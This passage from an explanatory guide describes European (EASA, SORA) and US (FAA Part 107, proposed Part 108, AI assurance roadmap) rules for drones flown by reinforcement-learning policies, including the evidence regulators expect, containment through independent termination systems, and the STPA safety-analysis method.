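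The proposal is a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that it allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for particular fields of aviation. Neither document would by itself give a team a complete route to approval for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

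In a 2026 paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, EASA describes the evidence it expects to see that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain. That evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, control of the training data, monitoring in service and records of every version. A team can prepare now by keeping such records and writing its geofence and other limits into the requirements.

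Until such rules exist, European drone operators rely mainly on the rules for the whole operation. A flight that needs a SORA assessment can gain approval partly through its containment, so an independent termination system can matter more than any evidence about the network. EASA excludes fully autonomous flights, in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, from the low-risk "open" category, which needs no advance authorisation.

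### US rules

In the United States, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules covers most commercial flights of drones under 55 lb (25 kg). It normally keeps them below 400 ft and within the pilot's sight, and it does not require an airworthiness certificate. The rules do not distinguish a neural network from an ordinary autopilot, but the remote pilot must be able to direct the drone well enough to comply with them, so a policy that nobody can override would be hard to fly legally.

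In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, under which manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards. The final rules may differ, so an operator should check the current text before designing a safeguard around the draft. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. It guides research and standards but does not give applicants an approved way to show compliance.

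The FAA has also sponsored a joint project in which civil aviation authorities learned STPA and evaluated its use in aircraft development and safety management. A team that uses STPA to analyse its policy and safeguards may therefore have a regulator who already knows the method, although no FAA rule requires it.
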